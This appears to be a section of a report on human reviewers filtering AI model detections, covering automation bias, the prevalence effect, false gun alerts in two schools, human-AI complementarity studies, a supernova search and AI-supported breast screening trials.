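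Laboratory work suggests one way rejection could become a habit. According to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who keep answering "no" may start to press the button too soon. Letting them correct their last answer removes these errors in easy searches but not in harder ones, so pressing too soon can't be the whole explanation.

Older research on vigilance also suggests that people miss rare signals. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in those experiments were brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The prevalence experiments are closer to a reviewer's work, but they varied how rare the targets were, not how long the queue was, so they are weaker evidence that long queues themselves do harm.

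### Two false alarms in schools

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged an object in the hand of Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Allen had been eating Doritos outside with friends after football practice. According to a lawsuit that four of the students filed in November 2026, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's staff looked at the image and passed it on.

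Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. The lawsuit alleges that police drew their guns, made the teenagers kneel and handcuffed them.

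The company's reviewers had accepted a false detection, and the district's reviewers had correctly rejected it within two minutes. But the principal, who had the original alert, didn't notice the cancellation until after hearing that police had cleared the grounds. The Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, and that the inspector general thought someone zooming in on the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation message.

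A rejection has little value if other people can still act on the original detection. The district says staff outside its safety department receive alerts only for awareness, but any of them could call the police. If each of 15 recipients overlooked one cancellation in 1,000 and called the police, about 15 of every 1,000 cancelled alerts would still bring a police response.

In a second case, on 9 December 2025, the reviewers' mistake led directly to a lockdown. Software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida. News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown* (2025) reports that the student wore camouflage and a tactical vest for a dress-up day and held a clarinet like a shouldered rifle. ZeroEyes says trained employees review its alerts before sending them. The alert went out, the school locked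 down and police searched the building. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told officers the weapon was probably an instrument.

Automation bias may have contributed. In The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that a person told that a computer has detected a gun, with seconds to decide, will lean toward calling it a weapon. But the company may instead have set a low threshold for alerts. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo denied that anyone had made an error and said that clients want an alert even with "a fraction of a doubt". The school district's superintendent said that the system had worked as intended.

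Both explanations lead to the same decision, so you can't tell from a single case which one is right. ZeroEyes could test for automation bias by telling some reviewers that an image was flagged as a threat and telling others that the same image is a routine check. A deliberately low bar also does more harm the more it is used. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, quoted in the same article, warns that false reports risk alarm fatigue and send armed police into schools to look for a shooter who isn't there.

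### Judging first and hiding the score

One remedy for automation bias is to let reviewers form an opinion before they see the model's output. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites experiments in which people relied too heavily on computer marks, especially when the marks appeared with the image rather than after they had made a first decision.

Judging before seeing the model's answer doesn't remove the bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but the rate must be higher among assessments where the expert was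 right at first and the AI was wrong.

The size of the effect also depends on who is judging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task in which people also answered before they saw the AI's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets. The cadets did not have a similar advantage in accepting correct advice.

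Reviewers can't judge detections entirely independently, because they know the model flagged every item in the queue. An agency can hide the confidence scores and mix in some unflagged images, so that reviewers can't be sure the model flagged a given image. But the extra images would also make real cases rarer in the queue, which could make reviewers stricter.

Some researchers have changed the model's message instead. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that readers detected cancers better when the framing made clear that the system makes mistakes. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced marks on mammograms with a text message beside the image and found that changing the message affected how well people detected cancer.

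*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding the model's less certain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives. The next section discusses whether showing confidence scores or explanations helps, and covers a meta-analysis of such designs.

### Planted cases

Airports in many countries insert fake weapons into the X-ray images of travellers' bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. Planted cases might also counter the prevalence effect by making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues tested this on students who searched for letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the real targets when no extra targets were planted and 75.6% when some were, and false alarms didn't increase significantly.

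When students had to look for two kinds of target and the researchers planted only one, the students got no better at finding the other. Similarly, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching simulated baggage were better at finding a rare tool when other tools appeared frequently, but frequent water bottles didn't help them find a rare gun. An agency that planted only obvious examples of manure spreading might therefore not help reviewers recognize the faint patches they are most likely to reject.

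Eye tracking gives another reason to doubt that planted cases would help reviewers of detections. The planted targets led students to look at the right item more often, but didn't significantly reduce how often they looked straight at a target and failed to recognise it. A model's box already shows the reviewer where to look, so the remaining mistakes are mostly failures of recognition.

Chen and Howe compared planted cases with a second reader. With planted cases, one person viewed each image and 44% of all images contained a target, while in the two-reader version, two people viewed each image and 4% contained one. Planting produced more hits but also more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling images with a target from those without. In the first of their two experiments, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image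 had no target when cases were planted, compared with 13.5 seconds in the two-reader version. The experiments were small and didn't use radiologists, but Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

### Feedback on outcomes

Feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward strictness was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms a correct "no", so people learn to expect the next answer to be "no" as well.

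Without feedback, people sometimes drift in the opposite direction. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people who sorted items one at a time widened their idea of a category as its members became rarer. An agency that never tells reviewers how their decisions turned out can't assume their standards will stay the same.

Summaries after a block of items had no reliable effect on strictness, but all the data came from one publication. Researchers have also reduced the prevalence effect by telling people they had missed more targets than they really had. An agency could hardly deceive its staff this way, but it could tell them about real misses found by auditing rejected detections. Without such an audit, reviewers hear only about the false positives they passed, which probably makes them stricter over time.

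### Shorter queues and second reviewers

Limiting the length of a queue might reduce alarm fatigue, but the closest experiments tested time rather than length, and their results are not encouraging. The pathology experts abandoned correct judgements about as often with time pressure as without it, although their errors were larger under pressure. Making people wait before they answer hasn't eliminated the prevalence effect, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between searches with and without time limits. An agency that shortens its queues should measure recall before and after to check whether it improves.

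The evidence on whether adding a second reviewer helps is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which a second reader reduced the prevalence effect. Two reviewers who share a queue see the same rare targets and model scores, which is another reason for them to make the same mistakes.

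At Kenwood, the second review worked, but its result didn't reach everyone who had received the alert. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, so that everyone sees the same information.

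## When model and reviewer together do better than either alone

A reviewer who makes all of these mistakes can still be worth having if the model makes different ones. A human and a model show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write this as an inequality in which the team's error must be smaller than both the human's and the model's.

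A weaker standard requires only that people do better with the model than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this human augmentation. If a person is right 60% of the time, a model 80% and the two together 75%, the model has helped the person. But the model alone would make fewer mistakes than the two together.

### Better on which measure?

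A model and reviewer together usually beat the model alone on one measure and the reviewer alone on another. Suppose 100,000 images contain 250 real cases, and a model flags 1,000 images, of which 200 are real. A reviewer then accepts 90% of the real detections and 15% of the false ones. For comparison, suppose an expert without the model has time to check 1,000 random images and makes no mistakes.

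| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone, 1,000 random images | 1% | 100% | 0.02 |
| Model alone, everything it flags | 80% | 20% | 0.32 |
| Model, then reviewer | 72% | 60% | 0.65 |

The expert alone would find only two or three of the 250 cases. The filter has higher recall than the expert and higher precision than the model, but it isn't the best of the three on either measure. It beats both only on a measure that combines recall and precision, such as F1, and another organisation might weigh the two differently.

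The table also overstates the filter's benefit, because a stricter threshold could raise the model's precision without a reviewer. If the model alone reached 60% precision and 72% recall at some threshold, the reviewer would add nothing.

Ferrario and colleagues have several objections to complementarity as a goal. It is a yes-or-no property, so a team that finds one extra case a year qualifies as fully as one that finds a hundred, regardless of the resources used. A model and a reviewer who both perform poorly can qualify by doing slightly better together. Nobody can measure complementarity until the correct answers are known, so a reviewer can't use it to decide whether to trust the model or their own judgment on the current detection. Ferrario and colleagues suggest treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a process is reliable, and weighing the gain against the resources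 it requires.

### Five premises and how they can fail

Adding a reviewer is worthwhile if the model finds enough of the real cases, people have time to check what it flags, the reviewer has evidence the model lacks and uses it well, and the benefit of removing false alarms outweighs the harm of wrongly rejecting real cases.

Precision can be high after review even when the model missed most of the real cases. If the model in the example had flagged only 20 of the 250 real cases, along with 80 false ones, review would still have raised precision from 20% to 60%, but recall would have been 7%.

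Reviewers run out of time as the amount of material grows, even if the model stays equally good. In *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications*, Wright, Lintott and colleagues (2017) ran a search for supernovae (exploding stars) in which volunteers checked about 5,800 images a week. They then considered LSST, a planned telescope survey that astronomers expected to produce about a million alerts a night. Even with 100,000 volunteers and software that discarded 90% of the false alarms, each remaining detection would be checked an average of 0.175 times, whereas Wright and colleagues wanted about ten checks.

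A reviewer who has evidence the model lacks can raise precision a great deal when real cases are rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. Taken by itself, a flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If their errors are independent, a flag from both means an 83% chance. But if both are reading the same X-ray, the second flag may add very little.

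Good evidence doesn't help a reviewer who gives it the wrong weight. For example, a reviewer who has learned that solar installations can look like manure might reject every dark rectangle, including those that are manure.

The last premise depends on values as much as accuracy. In the example, the reviewer removes 680 false detections and loses 20 real ones, a ratio of 34 to 1. With the much weaker pass rates suggested by the small overlap in Wisconsin, and a list that is 40% real, the reviewer removes only about two false detections for each real one lost, which might be acceptable when looking for manure but not when looking for tumours.

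### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only papers that reported how well humans did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. They expressed the results in Hedges' g, a difference in performance divided by the standard deviation, so that experiments with different scales could be compared.

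| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with humans alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where humans alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Results differed greatly depending on which was stronger. The combination outperformed both when people were stronger, but when the AI was stronger, people using it improved on their own performance and still did worse than the AI alone.

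Comparing the combination with the better partner is slightly biased against the combination, because whichever partner scored higher in an experiment may have done so partly by luck. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.46 and −0.54.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the contrast especially well because the researchers kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

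| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photos of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The results fit this explanation. If the errors had been independent, at least one partner would have been right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, so both tasks left room for improvement. But people who could barely tell a fake review from a real one also couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, and people and the AI may also have made the same mistakes more often on the reviews than on the birds.

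Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. A particular design could still help, since the average includes both good and bad explanations, and both calibrated and misleading scores. But an agency shouldn't assume that its reviewers will do better just because they see a score.

### How far the experiments resemble filtering

Accepting or rejecting a detection is a choice between fixed options, as were the tasks behind about 85% of the results in the analysis. On such tasks, the combination did worse by 0.27 than the person or model alone, whichever was better. People also made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, as reviewers do when they filter detections.

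In most of the experiments, however, the person and the AI each made a complete decision about every case, whereas in a filter the model searches and the person sees only what it flags. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide almost no evidence on whether dividing the work helps.

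The analysis also leaves out tasks that either a human or an AI can't do alone. This excludes much of the case for filtering, since WDNR staff were not going to look through 40,995 satellite images themselves.

The most useful result for an agency is probably that the relative skill of the model and the reviewer matters, but the agency has to compare them on the flagged items, not on all the material. A model may beat any person at finding manure in a whole winter of images and still be unable to separate real detections from false ones among its own highest scores. A reviewer who is worse overall but better at judging those flagged images can still improve the list.

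### Shared errors and shared evidence

Amin and colleagues (2026) try to explain these results mathematically. They consider a person who sees a model's recommendation but treats it as independent of what the person already knows, which is called correlation neglect. For example, a doctor who notices a shadow on a scan and then sees that the model has flagged it may count the shadow as evidence twice.

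In their model, the person and the AI each try to estimate a number from many small clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If P is the information that everyone starts with, H is the person's information and A is the AI's, then the average squared errors are:

person alone = 1 / (P + H)

AI alone = 1 / (P + A)

person with AI, ignoring overlap = 1 / T + 2λA / T², where T = P + H + A

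The last term is the penalty for overlap. It disappears when λ is zero because nothing is counted twice. The table uses P = H = 1 and an overlap of 25%.

| AI's information compared with the person's | Person alone | AI alone | Together, ignoring overlap | Together, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.385 |
| Twice as much | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
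| Three times as much | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.245 |

The person and the AI do better together until the AI has about 2.6 times as much information as the person, even though the person counts some clues twice. Beyond that point, the AI does better alone. A person who correctly allowed for the double counting would still improve on the AI's performance, but only slightly.

As overlap increases, combining the two helps over a narrower range. If the person already knows two-thirds of the AI's clues, an AI with less than two-thirds of the person's information makes the person do worse than they would alone. Above an overlap of 75%, one of the two always does better alone than they do together. That limit depends on the example's values of P and H, and the general formula is 1/2 + H / (2(P + H)).

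Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently strong AI will eventually do better alone. This conclusion depends on there being some overlap, on people never learning to allow for it, and on the model's bell-curve assumptions. It concerns numerical estimates rather than decisions to pass or reject. The mechanism still seems relevant to a reviewer who sees both a bold dark patch and a high confidence score. The patch probably caused the score, so a reviewer who treats them as two reasons to accept the detection will pass too many bold false positives.

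People often don't know how good a model is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study when a person can be sure of gaining from it anyway. In their basic setup, a person can always find a safe way to use the model's predictions if those predictions have at least some known minimum relationship with the truth and the person's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the model's. The safe approach is to give the model a small weight, based on the worst quality it could plausibly have.

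If the errors are positively correlated, the person can be sure of a gain only when

largest plausible error covariance < smallest plausible covariance of model and truth × share of the person's signal that is noise

Suppose the model's covariance with the truth is at least 0.5, and 40% of the variation in the reviewer's signal is noise. Their errors can then have a covariance of up to 0.2. For a better reviewer, with 10% noise, the limit falls to 0.05. A more skilled reviewer therefore needs a model whose errors are much less like their own.

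Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social science questions. Asking the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder also guarantee only that the person will do better than alone, which is augmentation, not complementarity as defined here. The difficulty comes from not knowing how the model's predictions relate to the truth, so an agency can avoid much of it by checking a sample of detections.

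Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that a rule combining only the two partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner only when the correlation between the partners' errors is below a cut-off. When both partners have the same accuracy, close to 50%, the cut-off is about equal to that accuracy.

The formula shouldn't be used when accuracy is far from 50%. Guo and colleagues derive it from a longer version, which gives a cut-off of 3.2 at 80% accuracy, although no correlation can exceed 1. They still apply the short version to partners with 75% and 80% accuracy. They also write that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder, but both versions of the formula give a higher, more lenient cut-off as accuracy rises.

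Their data are more useful as support for the general idea. In 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition models, pairs below the cut-off gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over the better partner. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. An agency could reasonably measure how often its reviewer and model make the same mistakes, but it shouldn't take a pass mark from this formula.

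### Volunteers and a neural network looking for supernovae

The supernova search by Wright and colleagues is a good test of a filter because they recorded the network's score and the volunteers' votes for every candidate the volunteers saw. The Pan-STARRS1 telescope photographs the same parts of the sky repeatedly, and software subtracts an older image from each new one. Whatever remains may be a supernova, or a flaw in the detector or the subtraction.

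A neural network scored each candidate and rejected those below 0.436. In testing, this threshold rejected about 5% of the real objects and passed 5% of the false ones. In the first live data, 3,384 candidates passed, of which 1,403 were real, a precision of 41%. At least seven volunteers then looked at the new image, the old one and the difference between them, and voted on whether the object was real.

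Wright and colleagues averaged the network's score and the share of volunteers who voted "real". They tested this average on 10,908 later candidates, treating experts' labels as the truth.

| False candidates accepted | Real ones kept, by votes | Real ones kept, by network score | Real ones kept, by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 10% | 41% |
| 5% | 44% | 30% | 64% |
| 10% | 54% | 53% | 76% |

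These columns correspond closely to an agency's choices. Almost every candidate had already passed the network's usual threshold, though the researchers lowered it for one week. Accepting candidates by votes is therefore an ordinary human filter, and accepting them by network score is a stricter threshold. When few false candidates were acceptable, the volunteers' votes did better than the stricter threshold, and the average of the two did better than either.

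The volunteers were good at producing a short, reliable list, but they did worse than the threshold when the aim was to keep nearly all the real objects. To keep 95% of them, a filter based on votes had to accept 75% of the false ones, compared with 53% for the network's score and 42% for the average. Some real but faint objects got very few votes, so a rule that kept them also accepted many false ones.

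The network often misclassified bright objects because its training examples were mostly faint, while volunteers found bright objects easy and struggled with faint ones. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.12, but this isn't a direct measure of how correlated their errors were, because it compares scores and covers only candidates the network had mostly accepted. The average of the two scores performed better than either alone, which is stronger evidence that their mistakes differed.

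The search also suggests that adding a confidence score to volunteers' judgments afterwards is better than showing them the score. Volunteers didn't need to see it or learn how much to trust it. Giving more weight to volunteers with good records improved the combination further, raising the share of real objects kept from 64% to 70% when 5% of false ones were accepted.

A strict veto by the volunteers would have lost some of this benefit, because averaging the two scores lets a high network score keep an object that most volunteers rejected. The volunteers also identified a supernova, SN 2016fev, that the network would have discarded at its usual threshold. It scored 0.39 during the week when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.3, and every volunteer who saw it voted that it was real.

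### Breast screening with an AI reader

In breast screening, a model and a radiologist can work together in two ways. Adding a reader that can flag mammograms raises recall, because a woman gets a closer look if any reader is worried. A consensus meeting, where radiologists discuss the flagged mammograms and decide which women to call back for more tests, is a filter, so it can only remove women from the flagged group.

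*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the strongest trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial doesn't test whether AI and radiologists together do better than either alone.

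Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (their specificity). The researchers could estimate these rates because they also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. These occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, the AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%.

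This is good evidence that radiologists do better with AI than without it. But no group was screened by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone.

An earlier Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system read mammograms from 55,581 women without seeing each other's assessments. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus meeting. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

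| Who read the mammogram first | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

In the "AI alone" row, two radiologists still discussed everything the AI flagged before any woman was recalled, so the name is misleading. This combination of a model followed by a human filter found almost as many cancers as the usual team. Adding one radiologist as a first reader found 15 more cancers than "AI alone".

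The meeting recalled 1,716 of the 6,002 women flagged by at least one reader, and 269 of those recalled had cancer. If the meeting dismissed no cancers, precision rose from 4.5% to 15.7%, a likelihood ratio of about 4. Dembrower and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had dismissed any, because only recalled women had further tests. For the same reason, the trial's data can be used to compare the readers with each other, but not to calculate the share of all cancers that any of them found.

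*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study with a similar design, also reports the number of recalls for each combination. It included 15,356 women, 115 of whom turned out to have cancer.

| Who read the mammogram first | Sent to the meeting | Recalled | Cancers found | Precision of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, on average | 887 | 494 | 88 | 17.8% |
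| AI alone | 1,223 | 424 | 102 | 24.1% |
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 | 15.2% |
| One radiologist and AI | 1,848 | 704 | 110 | 15.6% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 | 13.7% |

Without the meeting, the AI would have recalled 1,223 women, 8.3% of them with a confirmed cancer. The meeting nearly tripled that precision. The AI followed by the meeting found almost as many cancers as two radiologists followed by the meeting, with 265 fewer recalls.

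The result may make the AI's flags look more accurate than they were. Radiologists at the meeting could see the AI's output, and the original readers took part, so they may have recalled some women partly because a radiologist had also been worried. The meeting also dismissed 799 of the AI's flags, and the study didn't follow those women for long enough to find any cancers the meeting missed. If 1% of them had cancer, the meeting missed about eight cases. A study covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) suggests that longer follow-up may show some of an AI's apparent false positives to have been early cancers.

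A rule dismissing flags based only on calcium deposits with an AI score below 75 might have replaced part of the meeting's work, since none of those flags turned out to be cancer. But Lehnen and colleagues noticed this afterwards, so the rule would need testing on new patients.

The cancers each reader found also differed in type. Nine of the ten that only the AI found were invasive, but all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly, so finding them may do less good than the count suggests. The AI missed 13 cancers, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but they show why an organisation can't judge how much lost cases matter just by counting them.

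### Did the meeting use the AI's evidence well?

The ScreenTrustCAD data suggest that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a 2025 analysis of recall decisions at the meeting. Radiologists there recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and 22% of those recalled had cancer.

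The meeting recalled 142 of every 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist and found about five cancers, but it recalled 46 of every 1,000 flagged by the AI and found about ten. It was much stricter with the women flagged by the AI, although they had at least twice as many cancers.

Recalling more of the cases the AI flagged might still not have been worthwhile, because the ones the meeting rejected may have been much weaker than the ones it accepted. The researchers also point out that the AI may be flagging signs that are hard for a radiologist to see. If so, the meeting rejected those cases because it couldn't confirm what the AI had found, not because it was prejudiced against the AI. Either way, the meeting probably worked worst as a filter on the cases where the AI had most to add.

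Automation bias is the opposite mistake, and an agency can't assume which of the two its staff will make.

### What stronger models do to the value of review

As models improve, more tasks fall into the category where Vaccaro and colleagues found losses from combining model and reviewer. Face matching is a recent example. In the harder of the two tests by Phillips and colleagues, the software did better alone than with one person's help.

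The German screening study shows a similar decline in what an extra human reader adds. Two radiologists reading alongside the AI found 13 cancers that it had missed, but they also led to 414 more recalls, so only about 3% of the additional recalls found a cancer. That might still be worthwhile for the patients. The result applies to radiologists as first readers and not to the meeting, which removed far more of the AI's false alarms than it let through.

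A filter's results change even if the reviewer stays equally skilled. The table shows what happens to 1,000 detections when the reviewer always passes 90% of the real ones and 15% of the false ones.

| Model's precision | False detections removed | Real detections lost | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 680 | 20 | 60% |
| 60% | 340 | 60 | 90% |
| 90% | 85 | 90 | 98% |

Precision improves every time, but in the last row the reviewer loses more real cases than the false ones removed.

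The reviewer's pass rates will probably change as the model improves. A better model no longer flags the obvious hedges and buildings, so the false positives that remain look more like true positives. If the reviewer passed half of the false detections in the second row instead of 15%, review would remove 200 of them and still lose 60 real detections. People may also trust a better model too much. Amin and colleagues cite earlier research in which an update that made an AI more accurate could make the team less accurate, because people relied on it more.

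A specialist who drives to a field will still be useful, because they will have evidence that the model lacks. An office reviewer whose only extra evidence is a July photograph will lose that advantage once someone gives the model the same photograph.

An organisation can also use a better model to find more real cases instead of producing a cleaner list. If it lowers the threshold until precision is back at 20%, a reviewer with a likelihood ratio of 6 can still raise precision to 60%, and the list they review will contain more of the real cases than the old model found. This works only if reviewers have time for the extra detections and can recognise the harder cases among them. In the GEMINI screening study, described by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), people similarly rechecked cases that the AI had flagged and ordinary double reading had missed. Combined with a simulated reduction in second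 readings, this raised cancer detection by 10.4%, or about one more cancer per 1,000 women.

To find out whether a reviewer still helps, an agency could follow up a random tenth of the model's detections, whatever the reviewer decides. In Wisconsin, that would have been about 53 field investigations. The results would show the model's precision on its own, how many real cases the reviewer would have rejected, and whether a stricter threshold would have worked as well as the reviewer. With so few real cases, one winter would give only rough answers, and the agency would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.
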